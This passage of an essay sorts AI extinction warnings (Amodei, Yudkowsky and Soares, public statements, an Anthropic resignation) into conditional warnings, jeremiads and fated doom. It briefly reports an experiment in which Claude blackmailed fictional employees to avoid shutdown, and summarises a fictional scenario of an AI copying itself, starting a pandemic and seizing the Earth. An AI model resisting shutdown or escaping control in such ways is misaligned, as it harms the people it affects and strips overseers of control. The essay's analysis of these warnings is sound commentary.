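Another complaint is that the theory can absorb any counterexample, because Bercovitch can treat fiercer dissent as a sign of greater loyalty. Commonplace's *The Jews and the Jeremiad* partly defends him, arguing that he did not belittle resistance but doubted how different it really was. That doubt is reasonable as long as some dissent could turn out to be different. In Commonplace's *Reconsidering The American Jeremiad*, Nancy Bentley doubts that the form still renews itself. Bercovitch had tied it to a well-functioning capitalism, and she asks what happens to a story about decline when the economy is actually declining.

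### How the jeremiad differs from Jonah's message and from fated doom

Nineveh had no covenant with Jonah's God, so its king could not appeal to a founding promise. He said "Who knows?" and hoped. Torrey told his hearers that they had a "Covenant Right" and could "comfortably and confidently" pray for recovery. The Ninevites also had less to gain, since successful repentance would only let them go on living in Nineveh, whereas New England would regain its lost glory. A jeremiad needs an audience that already shares a story about who it is, so it works poorly on outsiders, who did not break the promise it describes.

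The jeremiad is further still from fated doom, since its speakers tell people that they can escape and how. Like apocalyptic speakers, though, they are confident about how the story ends, which is what Wycoff complained of in Buber's socialism. People who are certain of rescue may become complacent and feel no more need to prevent the disaster than people who are certain of doom.

### Amodei's test for humanity

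Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude. On 26 January 2026 he published an essay of about 20,000 words on the dangers of AI. The headline of *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) describes the essay as a must-read, though more for its remedies than its warnings.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean systems that are more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. In January he thought they might be one or two years away. He fears that they might turn on humanity, that terrorists might use them to kill millions, that a government might use them to seize power, and that they might upend the economy or have other unforeseen effects.

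Amodei opens with a scene from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask an alien civilisation how it survived its technological adolescence without destroying itself. He writes that humanity is entering the same rite of passage, which "will test who we are as a species". He took the image from Carl Sagan, who wrote the novel behind the film, and nothing suggests that he had Puritan sermons in mind. But he puts his audience in much the same position as Torrey did when he told New England that it stood before God "upon our great Trial for Life and Death". Amodei says humanity's survival will depend on its character and determination, "our spirit and our soul".

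The promised future comes from Amodei's earlier essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which describes a civilisation that has dealt with the risks of AI and uses it to cure disease and spread prosperity. In the new essay he says that people can overcome the dangers if they act "decisively and carefully", and even that the odds are good, with a "hugely better world" on the other side. His promise is similar in structure to Torrey's "all will be well", but it rests on odds rather than a covenant.

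The essay is perhaps two-thirds of a jeremiad, since it mostly lacks an account of decline. An adolescent has not fallen from an earlier state, and Amodei's good society lies entirely in the future. He writes that Rockefeller and Carnegie felt they owed something to society, and that this spirit "seems to be increasingly missing today". He also regrets that politicians who worried about AI in 2023 and 2024 had turned to its opportunities by 2026, when the danger was closer. But these complaints are about rich people and politicians, and he never claims that humanity once kept a promise it has now broken.

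Its call to action is as urgent as Torrey's. He writes that people close to the technology must tell the truth about it and convince everyone else that it matters, and then enough people must stand on principle even when it costs them money. "We have no time to lose", he concludes. His specific proposals include better methods for training AI systems and examining their inner workings, laws that make developers disclose their safety practices, limits on chip exports to authoritarian countries, and higher taxes on the fortunes that AI creates.

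Amodei would not welcome the comparison with a sermon. Early in his essay he tells readers to avoid "doomerism", by which he partly means the belief that doom is inevitable, which he calls both false and self-fulfilling. He also uses the word for a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about AI risk, which he associates with sensational social media accounts that demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. In a footnote he adds that prophecies of doom are unhelpful for the same reasons as prophecies of salvation.

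The first sense is fated doom, and Amodei is right to distinguish it from his own view. The second conflates a tone, a kind of evidence and a set of policies. A reader could easily conclude from the passage that anyone who calls for a ban on superintelligence is a doomer, even if their warning is conditional. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the AI commentator Zvi liked much of the essay but objected that this passage narrows what people may say.

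Amodei separately answers the technical argument for doom made by some pessimists, who hold that AI systems trained on many different goals will inevitably learn to seek power because power helps with nearly all of them. He replies that this treats a loose argument about incentives as proof, and that real systems are much stranger than single-minded pursuers of a goal. In Anthropic's experiments, Claude has blackmailed fictional employees to avoid a shutdown. Amodei thinks such behaviour could, but would not necessarily, become catastrophic in a more capable system.

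Amodei says that stopping powerful AI, or even slowing it substantially, is "fundamentally untenable", and that its creation was probably inevitable from the moment people invented the transistor. He regards its arrival as close to fated but what happens afterwards as undecided. His warning is conditional, but the condition is that people build AI well, and he doesn't offer not building it as a choice.

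### A warning with no promised future

The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch*, which appeared a few months later, is mainly an attack on warnings like Amodei's, but it also contains its own warning: "We are sprinting toward a cliff." The article argues that everyone in the AI race knows the dangers but nobody can risk stopping, because a company that tried would lose its staff to competitors and be sued by its investors, while China would keep going.

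The article describes a better past, or at least a less bad one, in which the physicists who built the atomic bomb worked under government control, with a definite enemy and a definite end to the project. Many of them later campaigned for arms control. But the writer does not ask anyone to restore those conditions, and describes no better society that AI developers or the public could reach by reforming. The writer attacks promises of that kind, comparing technologists who make them to Pangloss, the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who explains every catastrophe as part of the best of all possible worlds. The article ends with Voltaire's advice to cultivate our garden, which here means looking after the people and institutions close at hand, though the writer admits that this will not stop the race.

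A jeremiad has to offer a promise that its audience can still claim, and this article offers none. It can still be a conditional warning, because many of those, such as the call to mend the dam, promise only that the disaster will be avoided. The writer comes close to announcing fated doom in the passage about the race, which says that the system would not let the companies stop even if they wanted to. But the writer also rejects resignation and complains that talk of inevitability has replaced politics.

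### When the company that builds AI gives the warning

Bercovitch was writing about loyalty to a nation, so his criticism has to be adapted before it applies to Amodei. In his account, Americans who say the country has betrayed its mission end up recommitting everyone to that mission. The equivalent for Amodei would be a warning about AI that leaves its audience more committed to building AI.

Much of the essay fits the jeremiad. It begins with the possible destruction of humanity and recommends that responsible people build the technology with more care, which is how Anthropic describes its own work. In a footnote, Amodei mentions an alternative that the computer scientist Bill Joy had proposed twenty-five years earlier, the "relinquishment" of whole areas of dangerous technology. Amodei says that Joy's essay affected him deeply, but he finds it too pessimistic and rejects the proposal.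 The jeremiad's national theme is also present, since he wants democracies to proceed fast enough to "comfortably beat the autocracies". Kahn's headline praised the remedies, while The New Republic found them reasonable but far too modest for someone who believes that AI could destabilise civilisation within a year or two.

Amodei argues that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, so if one company declined to build it, others would build it almost as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian states would carry on, and he sees no way to make them keep to an agreement when the technology is worth so much to them. He would rather deny them chips to gain a few years, which the democracies could spend building more carefully under common rules. He wanted those rules to start small because badly aimed laws waste effort and provoke a backlash, and because the people bound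 by them may not believe in the danger and might be right.

John Murphy's version of the criticism, that the jeremiad asks individuals to repent and leaves institutions alone, fits Amodei less well. Amodei talks about character, but he also says that voluntary good behaviour will not be enough, because the worst companies can endanger everyone, and that the only solution is legislation. He goes further in a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, arguing that the risks are now clear enough for binding regulation modelled on US aircraft certification. Independent testers would examine the most powerful models for their usefulness in cyberattacks and biological weapons, the danger of losing control of them, and their ability to speed up AI research. The government could block a model that failed. He adds that stronger measures may become necessary if AI comes to resemble nuclear material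 more than aircraft.

A company that asks the state to control its products is calling for more than a change of heart. But Amodei proposes state power only over the release of models, so a company could keep developing models it could not sell. The commitment to building AI remains in both essays, and to that extent Bercovitch's criticism holds.

Bercovitch's theory cannot settle whether that is a fault. It depends on whether the countries able to build powerful AI could agree to stop and check that the others had stopped. If they couldn't, careful building may be the best course left, and it would be unfair to blame Amodei for recommending it. If they could, the essay turns its readers away from the safest option in a few paragraphs near the end. Amodei's own proposals make a pause harder to dismiss than he allows. He says that export controls on chips appear mostly to work and could hold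 back authoritarian states for a few years, until those states learn to make their own. The same controls might also help to enforce a pause of about that length, if governments wanted one, but he doesn't consider using them that way. Anthropic would lose a great deal in such a pause, so readers have good reason to look for a second opinion on whether it is possible.

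## How to decide which mode an AI extinction warning follows

In Amodei's warning, extinction depends on whether people build AI well. In others, it depends on whether they build it at all, and some speakers state no condition. To sort these warnings, a reader has to find out what each speaker thinks people can still change, and six questions can help.

| Question | Answer typical of a conditional warning | Answer typical of fated doom |
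| --- | --- | --- |
| What condition does the disaster depend on? | Something people do, such as building superintelligence | Nothing that people can change |
| How likely does the speaker think that condition is? | Any figure, provided that somebody could lower it | A figure that nobody could lower |
| Whom does the speaker address, and can they act? | People with some power over the outcome | Anyone, since nobody has power over it |
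| What remedy does the speaker name? | A law, treaty or decision that would prevent the disaster | None, or advice on how to face the end |
| Is the date fixed? | No, or it is a deadline for acting | Yes, it is the appointed time of the end |
| What does the speaker do besides warn? | Works for the remedy | Prepares for the end, or waits |

A warning's mode depends on its condition and how likely that condition is to be met. The audience, remedy, date and conduct are clues to what a speaker thinks when they have not said so plainly. Counting how many answers favor each mode does not work. For example, Jonah's warning looks like fated doom on condition, remedy, date and conduct, and his audience is the main sign that it was conditional.

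A speaker's conduct is usually the weakest clue. A person who lobbies for a treaty probably thinks a treaty could work, but people also campaign without hope, and a person who builds a bunker may be doing so only as a precaution.

### Why the condition and its likelihood need separate answers

Suppose a speaker thinks there is a 95% chance of extinction if anyone builds superintelligence, and a 90% chance that somebody will build it. Counting only disaster caused by building it, the speaker's P(doom) is

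0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, or 85.5%.

Now suppose governments sign a treaty that cuts the chance of building to 10%. The speaker still thinks superintelligence is just as dangerous, but the total falls to

0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095, or 9.5%.

The treaty lowers the risk by 76 percentage points without making the technology safer. A speaker who thought nothing could change either number would be close to announcing fated doom, with a 14.5% chance of avoiding it by luck.

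The 9.5% total alone does not show which of the two probabilities to try to lower. Someone who thinks superintelligence has a 10% chance of being built and a 95% chance of killing everyone if built would reduce the risk most by preventing it from being built. Another speaker might reverse those two numbers and reach the same total, but safer ways of building it would then help most.

A reader can also work backwards from a very high figure, because the product of the two probabilities is never larger than either one. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told the columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. If Yudkowsky meant a death caused by superintelligence, he must have thought it at least 99.5% likely that somebody would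 build it in Roose's lifetime. That is a very pessimistic forecast of what people will do, but it leaves open whether they could choose not to build it.

### Two public statements, one with a remedy

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence released in May 2023, says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

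The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." It gives no condition, probability or date. The best clue to its mode is the word "mitigating", since nobody can mitigate a disaster that will happen whatever people do. The statement is therefore a conditional warning, but it doesn't specify whether the danger lies in building superintelligence, building it carelessly or failing to regulate it.

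The centre kept the sentence short on purpose, to open up discussion and show how many experts took the risk seriously. Fewer people would probably have signed a more specific demand, since the head of an AI company can support "mitigating" a risk without supporting a halt. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, went a little further in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), asking for guardrails, new institutions and as much international effort as countries had put into reducing the risk of nuclear war.

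The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. It mentions extinction only in the introduction, at the end of a list of concerns that starts with people becoming economically obsolete. The statement is more a demand than a warning, but it has a clear condition and remedy. More than 71,000 people have signed it, though only governments could impose the prohibition.

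The signatories do not all describe the remedy the same way. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says it is not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. A government drafting the law would need to settle this difference, but it does not affect which mode the warning follows, because a ban and a safety requirement both assume that people can keep dangerous systems from being built.

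By autumn 2026 the Center for AI Safety was supporting a more specific request. Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a pledge led by popular online video creators, asks for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The centre promises to deliver the signatories' names to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

### Coxon's accusation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old AI researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic, where he had spent three years, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Constantin's *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (2026) cites a Bloomberg figure of more than 150 million views.

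Coxon's warning is conditional, though he implies the condition through an accusation, as the Hebrew prophets often did. In the posts that Zeteo quotes, he does not ask for a law or a treaty, but he says that neither company "is acting responsibly", which would be an odd complaint if the companies had no choice. The warning's weakness is practical, because readers who believe him will blame the companies without knowing what to demand.

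Coxon told the news site Axios that he had left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested. Constantin reports this, along with Coxon's comment that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. Giving up the shares is good evidence that he was sincere, but it does little to show which mode his warning follows, because a fatalist might also resign to spend the remaining years on something else.

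Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, gave a better clue when he defended the warning. He wrote that he would burn his own shares for a 1% higher chance of getting out of the situation alive, which implies that he thinks the odds can change.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, that is, getting it to pursue the goals its makers intend. His figure could reflect very different views of how dangerous superintelligence would be. If he counts only deaths caused by superintelligence and thinks it has an 80% chance of arriving within the decade, he must put the chance that it would then kill everyone above 12.5%. If he thinks it has a 20% chance of arriving, he must put that chance above 50%.

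### Yudkowsky's remedy without hope

Yudkowsky had offered a much more detailed remedy in TIME on 29 March 2023. He was responding to an open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for at least six months. He had refused to sign it because he thought it asked for too little.

He expected everyone to die if somebody built a sufficiently powerful AI "under present conditions". He thought survival was possible in principle, but would take new scientific insights and perhaps thirty years or more of safety work. He therefore called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs. Governments would shut down the big computer clusters, track every specialised chip sold and lower the limit on computing power as training methods improved. They would also have to be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

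Two days later he added a note saying he did not expect anyone to adopt the proposal, and wrote, "I expect that we all die". In the next paragraph he said that if many people decided one day that they did not want to die, a coalition of nuclear-armed countries could do what he had described, "and maybe we wouldn't die".

Yudkowsky thinks that people could stop developing AI but almost certainly will not. His view differs from fatalism, though the two can look alike, because a treaty would relieve him and a fatalist would have no reason to be relieved. He wrote that if governments adopted his policy, he and his partner would hold each other and say that a miracle had happened.

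### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put the condition in the title of their 2025 book. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they included the "if" deliberately.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* states a narrower condition in its text than in its title. It says everyone will die if any group builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI. People could therefore escape by not building it, or by learning to build it in a very different way. *Are you just pessimistic?*, a page on the book's website, says that humanity could put itself in a good position to build superintelligence safely, given a lot more time.

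Yudkowsky and Soares start their argument for the second half of the title with how developers make AI. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a system gives good answers, without understanding what the numbers encode. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a system trained to succeed will come to pursue goals, though not necessarily the ones its developers wanted. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a liking for sugar because it contains energy, and people then invented sweeteners that contain none. They think most goals an AI could acquire would give it no reason to keep humans alive, and that a superintelligence would win any conflict.

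Kraus doubts several of these steps. Unlike evolution, engineers can pause the process, test the system and change it. Less capable AI might help people align more capable AI, and even a hostile system might fail to take over. These are serious objections to the claim that everyone would die, but they do not change which mode the warning follows. If Kraus is right, Yudkowsky and Soares have given a conditional warning that is mistaken or too confident.

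Three chapters tell the story of an AI called Sable, which steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and takes over the Earth. *One Extinction Scenario*, another page on the website, says that the story "isn't a prediction" and points out that a long chain of plausible steps is unlikely as a whole. If each of ten steps has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance of all ten is only about 11%. The authors are sure of the ending because they think most other routes lead to it too. Similarly, people can be sure that a strong chess program will beat them without knowing its moves in advance.

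This confidence about the end resembles the apocalyptic mode, but Yudkowsky and Soares claim that the ending becomes fixed only after somebody builds the machine. Buber's apocalyptic writer claimed that the whole course of history was already fixed.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* comes closest to fated doom when it says that superintelligence "will predictably be developed at some point". Combined with the title, this seems to mean that everyone will die, though "at some point" could be after a long delay, when developers have better methods. The book also says that "its creation can still be prevented", in a passage quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website. Its reasons for expecting superintelligence are that companies want to build it and would profit from it, that AI could speed up AI research, and that no law of physics rules it out. These are reasons to think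 that developers will succeed if they carry on, but they don't show that nobody can stop them.

The remedy is an international treaty under which governments would monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down research that could lead to superintelligence. The authors cite the Cold War and ozone depletion as dangers humanity has dealt with before. They add that even fifty-fifty odds of extinction would be more than enough reason for an aggressive international response, so a reader can accept the remedy without sharing their certainty.

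Soares writes for the general public but also wants to reach governments. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, he says that he has been talking to elected officials since mid-2023. He describes dinners at which other guests raised AI-assisted terrorism and an official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence, which the official thought people might create within three years. Soares says that the officials who agree with him cannot solve the problem unless many more join them, in the United States and abroad. He gives no date for the disaster. The heads of AI laboratories have said that AI could outperform human AI researchers in one to four years, and Soares hopes but does not know that they are wrong.

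The book is among the clearest conditional warnings about AI, although its tone suggests otherwise. Yudkowsky had sounded closer to fated doom in 2022, when he announced a strategy of "death with dignity". Kraus mentions that the New York Times has called him "AI's prophet of doom". That label describes the book more accurately in Buber's sense of "prophet" than in the everyday one.

### Harari's darkness and the study of prophetic memory

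Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh (2026) suggest in *Prophetic memory* that the historian Yuval Noah Harari is perhaps the most clear-cut AI doomer. They quote *Nexus*, his 2024 history of information networks, where he writes that AI might extinguish "the light of consciousness itself" and leave the universe in utter darkness. They compare this with Jeremiah 4, where the prophet looks at the heavens and finds no light, then looks at the earth and finds no people.

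Harari's sentence, however, begins with "if we mishandle it", which makes the warning conditional but leaves the condition vague. Avoiding mishandling could mean building AI carefully, as Amodei recommends, or not building superintelligence at all. Harari gives no probability or date. The main remedy in *Nexus* is to build institutions that can find and correct their own mistakes, which is sensible advice for almost any danger. Harari became more specific when he signed the October 2025 statement. Hardin quotes him as saying that superintelligence is "completely unnecessary" and that people should build controllable tools instead.

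Lagerkvist and colleagues argue that prominent people in AI draw on a shared cultural memory of biblical prophecy and apocalypse, mostly without realising it. They find that the same speakers promise salvation and threaten doom. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2022 that people could cure all diseases and colonise space, and the next year he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. If prophetic and apocalyptic patterns always occur together, separating them might be a mistake.

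The study shows that the patterns mix, but mainly in imagery, tone and claims to authority. A speaker can use dark apocalyptic imagery while telling people how to avoid disaster. Some of the evidence is also weak. The authors think Altman sounds like a biblical seer when he says "we'll see in the coming years", a phrase that any business forecaster might use. They admit that it may sound commonplace but reply that what matters is who says it. They also collected material partly by searching for AI together with words such as "apocalypse" and "doomsday", so they were likely to find apocalyptic language, though they do not claim to have covered everything.

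Their conclusion about what a warning leaves open is close to the one the six questions give. They observe that a biblical prophet's presence was a reason for hope, because it meant that people might still avert the catastrophe or that some might survive it. They think this may be how to understand Harari.

Two quotations from Yudkowsky show why it is better to sort statements than speakers. In his TIME article, he makes the warning conditional, writing that everyone will die "if we go ahead on this". In a 2024 interview with the Guardian, he said humanity's "current remaining timeline looks more like five years than 50 years". He allowed that it could be two years or ten, so even here he set no date. But he estimated when the end would come without giving a condition or a remedy, and anyone who read only that remark could reasonably take it for fated doom.

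### The "if" in religious apocalypticism

Looking for an "if" may not be enough to sort these warnings. In Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*, Russell Johnson, who works in religious studies at the University of Chicago, points out that religious apocalypticism tends to have an "if" too, because it holds that at least some people will be spared if they are faithful. He compares this with the claim that people will be spared if they align AI with human values.

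A warning that makes salvation depend on faith can still be apocalyptic in Buber's sense, because faith decides only who is saved and the world ends either way. Aligning AI, by contrast, would prevent the extinction itself.

Johnson is right, though, that a conditional warning can still treat much as inevitable. He complains that talk of extinction encourages developers to spend even more on the AI that "we will inevitably create", so that it turns out well. Speakers who reason this way treat the technology as unavoidable but the deaths as avoidable. It therefore helps to ask separately whether the speaker thinks people can prevent superintelligence and whether they can prevent the deaths. Amodei regards the arrival of powerful AI as close to fated but thinks people can prevent the deaths, while Yudkowsky and Soares think people can prevent both. A warning about superintelligence is fated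 doom only if the speaker believes people can prevent neither.

### Nordmann's objection to "if and then"

Other critics think conditional warnings are misleading even when the "if" is explicit. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made this objection in a 2007 article about nanotechnology. He criticised statements that begin with a technology that might be possible and go on to a consequence that seems to need attention now. Once people are discussing the consequence, he argued, they stop asking whether the technology will ever exist and treat a possibility as a fact they have to deal with. Nordmann called this a "radical foreshortening of the conditional".

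Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) apply the objection to AI extinction. On their account, someone who hears "if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies" may picture the deaths so vividly that a treaty seems urgent before they have asked whether anyone can build superintelligence. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They report that critics worry such warnings draw attention and money away from existing problems, including the power of the largest technology companies and the use of AI to police vulnerable groups.

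One reply is that the "if" in these warnings describes something companies are already attempting. The Future of Life Institute notes in its statement that many of them openly aim to build superintelligence in the coming decade. They may fail, but their attempt is a good reason to ask what would happen if they succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that superintelligence is possible, so they do not rely on readers to assume it.

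The "if" also has a different purpose. In a debate about the ethics of a future brain implant, people may take the implant for granted and discuss how to live with it. People who want to ban superintelligence are trying to prevent the condition from being met, so they have every reason to keep it explicit. They also don't have to assume that superintelligence will be built. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance of superintelligence, and a 50% chance that it would kill everyone if built, would put the risk of extinction at 5%, far more than most people would accept from a bridge or an aeroplane.

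This defends the "if" well, but the "then" less well. Companies' attempts to build superintelligence are not evidence that it would kill everyone, and Kraus's doubts on that point still need an answer. Nordmann's objection also applies fully to anyone who quotes a 95% risk of extinction if superintelligence is built as if it were the overall chance of extinction, because they leave out the probability that somebody builds it.

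The review also has limits. Bareis and colleagues searched two academic databases in September 2024, a year before Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out, and they acknowledge that much of the debate takes place in blogs, books and commentaries. Their complaint about unsupported claims may be fair to the papers they read but not to the book. On the competition for attention, Soares replies that rules about deepfakes or bioterrorism would not stop anyone from building superintelligence. That is true, but how a government should divide its effort depends partly on how likely it thinks superintelligence is.

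### Common sorting errors

A warning's tone does not show which mode it follows. A frightening warning can be conditional, and a speaker can calmly announce fated doom by saying that superintelligence is coming and that no decision will change the outcome. Readers often sort warnings by tone anyway. According to Constantin, a Pentagon official dismissed Coxon's warning as a doom loop, a phrase that does not address whether the companies are racing or whether they could stop.

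Another mistake is to treat different disasters as the same. After Coxon's resignation, Paul Christiano, former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, wrote of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) presents this as support for a warning about extinction. Loss of control could kill everyone, but it could also leave people alive without power over their future. A reader needs to know which disaster a warning describes before asking what would prevent it.

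Warnings that include dates are easy to misread because people hear "could happen by" as "will happen in". Coxon said that AI developers thought the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade, which leaves open the possibility that it never will. A year in a title, as in the scenario *AI 2027*, makes this misreading easier.

Readers may also mistake their own pessimism for the speaker's. The Ethics Unwrapped review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book ends with doubt that the world will manage to delay superintelligence for long enough. The reviewers may be right, but their doubt does not make the book's warning fatalistic. The mode depends on what the speaker thinks people can do. If the speaker overestimates this, the warning is still conditional, though it may be useless.

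The opposite mistake is to assume that any stated condition could be met. "Humanity will die unless every programmer on Earth becomes incorruptible" is phrased as a conditional warning, but nobody could meet the condition, and a speaker who knew that would be announcing fated doom. Yudkowsky conceded that a plan requiring every country to join voluntarily would be impossible, so he proposed one that a coalition could enforce without Russia's agreement.

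## How to read statements that AI doom is certain

In October 2026 Nate Soares said on a podcast that he had not paid into his retirement account for about ten years. When the host asked whether humanity more likely than not had less than a decade left, he said it looked that way to him. He also said "I don't think it's inevitable", and that he was doing everything he could to stop it. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports all three remarks, but its headline mentions only the savings, so someone who read only the headline could think Soares had given up.

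Other people have gone further and said explicitly that humanity cannot survive. They may mean this as a forecast, a way to keep working without hope of success, a shock to rouse listeners, or an expression of resignation.

### What a hopeless sentence can be for

Suppose an engineer who has inspected the cracked dam says, "This town is finished." If she says it to an insurer, she is probably making a forecast. She might say it to a colleague while they fill sandbags, because she thinks they will work better once they stop counting on success. She might say it to councillors who ignored her report, to frighten them into paying for repairs. Or she might mean that nobody can do anything, and go home.

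| Use of the sentence | Evidence for it |
| --- | --- |
| Forecast | The speaker gives odds or a rough date, and revises them when news comes in |
| Way to keep working | The speaker is talking to fellow workers about morale, and carries on with the work |
| Shock | The speaker is talking to people who have not acted, and goes on to demand something |
| Resignation | The speaker drops the work and cannot name any event that would make it worth resuming |

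A statement can serve several of these purposes at once, and some evidence of a speaker's attitude is weaker than it looks. Soares's decision not to save for retirement shows that he believes his own forecast, but not that he is resigned to it. Someone who expects to die within ten years has little use for a pension, whether or not people could prevent the death. Continuing to work is also weak evidence that a speaker isn't resigned, since people carry on out of habit or for the salary. Taking up new work is stronger evidence when that work would make sense only if people could still prevent the disaster.

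The essay *Today might be my last birthday*, with its fatalistic title, is a good example of a shock. Its writer once thought governments could not be sane enough to step in, but no longer believes that. The writer argues that the AI supply chain has many chokepoints, and that if the United States could not halt the race alone, it could do so together with China. Samuel Torrey used a similar method in 1683, when he quoted God's refusal to relent in order to hurry people who still had time.

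### Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky announced on the forum LessWrong that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had a new strategy, "Death With Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard to. Since survival was "unattainable", he argued, people should aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

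His reasons were partly technical. MIRI had not worked out how to align a very capable AI, and he thought nobody else's research would do it in time. His other reasons concerned how companies behave. He imagined a DeepMind researcher finding signs that a system might be planning to deceive its operators. Nobody can tell the managers what to do about it, the evidence is uncertain and rivals are close behind, so the project goes ahead. He added that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

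Read on its own, that passage presents doom as fated. But most of the post is Yudkowsky answering his own questions, and the first is whether dying with dignity means accepting certain death and giving up a hopeless fight. He answers "Don't be ridiculous", because giving up would not improve the odds of survival. He tells readers to keep improving those odds without setting their hearts on success.

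Much of the advice is about self-deception. A person with a doubtful plan may reason that everyone is dead if it fails, so they might as well assume it will work. Yudkowsky objected that people who reason this way seldom stop at one assumption. After three assumptions, each with a one-in-five chance of being true, they are planning for a world with a probability of 0.8%. He thought that if people survived, it would be through some luck that nobody had predicted, and that only those with an accurate picture of their situation could use it. For the same reason, he ruled out both lying to keep spirits up and resorting to desperate or unethical schemes, which he expected to fail anyway.

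One passage does sound resigned, although in it Yudkowsky describes reducing his effort, not ending it. He wrote that he had fought hardest when the chance of survival seemed to be about 50%, had burned himself out to some degree, and was now trying "a little less hard".

### Measuring dignity in log odds

Yudkowsky measured dignity by humanity's log odds of survival, which express probability in a form that makes small chances easier to compare.

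The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. A 1% chance of survival is therefore odds of 1 to 99, written 1:99. If *p* is the probability, then

log odds = log₂ (*p* / (1 − *p*)).

With logarithms to base 2, each doubling of the odds adds one unit, called a bit, to the log odds. Doubling the odds of survival from 1:99 to 2:99 raises the log odds from about −6.63 bits to about −5.63, but raises the chance of survival only from 1% to about 2%. From even odds, the same one-bit gain would raise the chance from 50% to about 67%.

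| Doublings | Odds of survival | Chance of survival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1:99 | 1% |
| 1 | 2:99 | 2% |
| 3 | 8:99 | 7% |
| 5 | 32:99 | 24% |
| 7 | 128:99 | 56% |

The chance of survival, plotted against its log odds, forms an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Yudkowsky called this the logistic success curve and thought humanity was near the bottom, where good work barely changes the percentage. Measuring progress in bits, each a doubling of the odds, lets people there see that they have achieved something. Seven doublings would raise the chance of survival from 1% to better than even, though Yudkowsky told readers not to expect that many.

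The definition also shows that he cannot have meant "unattainable" literally. A probability of exactly zero stays zero when doubled and has no finite log odds, so nobody could add a bit to it. Both zeros must therefore be rounded figures in his joke about a project that doubles the chance of survival "from 0% to 0%". Because log odds rise with probability, any plan that adds dignity in his sense also makes survival more likely, so a strict fatalist would have no use for the scale.

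### How much of it was a joke

The last question in Yudkowsky's post is whether it is all an April Fool's joke. He answers, "Why, of course!" He then calls the post a preview of what he might have to say later if matters became that desperate, and many readers could not tell what to believe.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, wrote a clarification that Yudkowsky and Soares both endorsed. He said the title and the answer about April Fool's Day were the jokes. He pointed out that neither a belief that doom is likely nor a frame of mind is a strategy. The rest of the post stated Yudkowsky's honest views, though figures such as 0% were used loosely.

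Bensinger called it obviously false that MIRI had given up on reducing the risk. He confirmed that a plurality of its research leadership, weighted by influence over decisions, thought humanity's chance of success was very low, but he denied that every researcher put it below 5%. In a survey he had run a year earlier, five MIRI researchers had put the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

Five answers are too few to describe an organisation, as Bensinger acknowledged, and the people who replied may have been unusually gloomy or cheerful. But the answers do show that the staff did not all agree. They implied chances of success ranging from 2% to 34%, a gap of more than four and a half bits. One more bit, which doubles the odds, would have raised each of the three more hopeful estimates by about 16 percentage points and the gloomiest by only 2. Two people at the same institute could therefore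 reasonably have valued another year's work quite differently.

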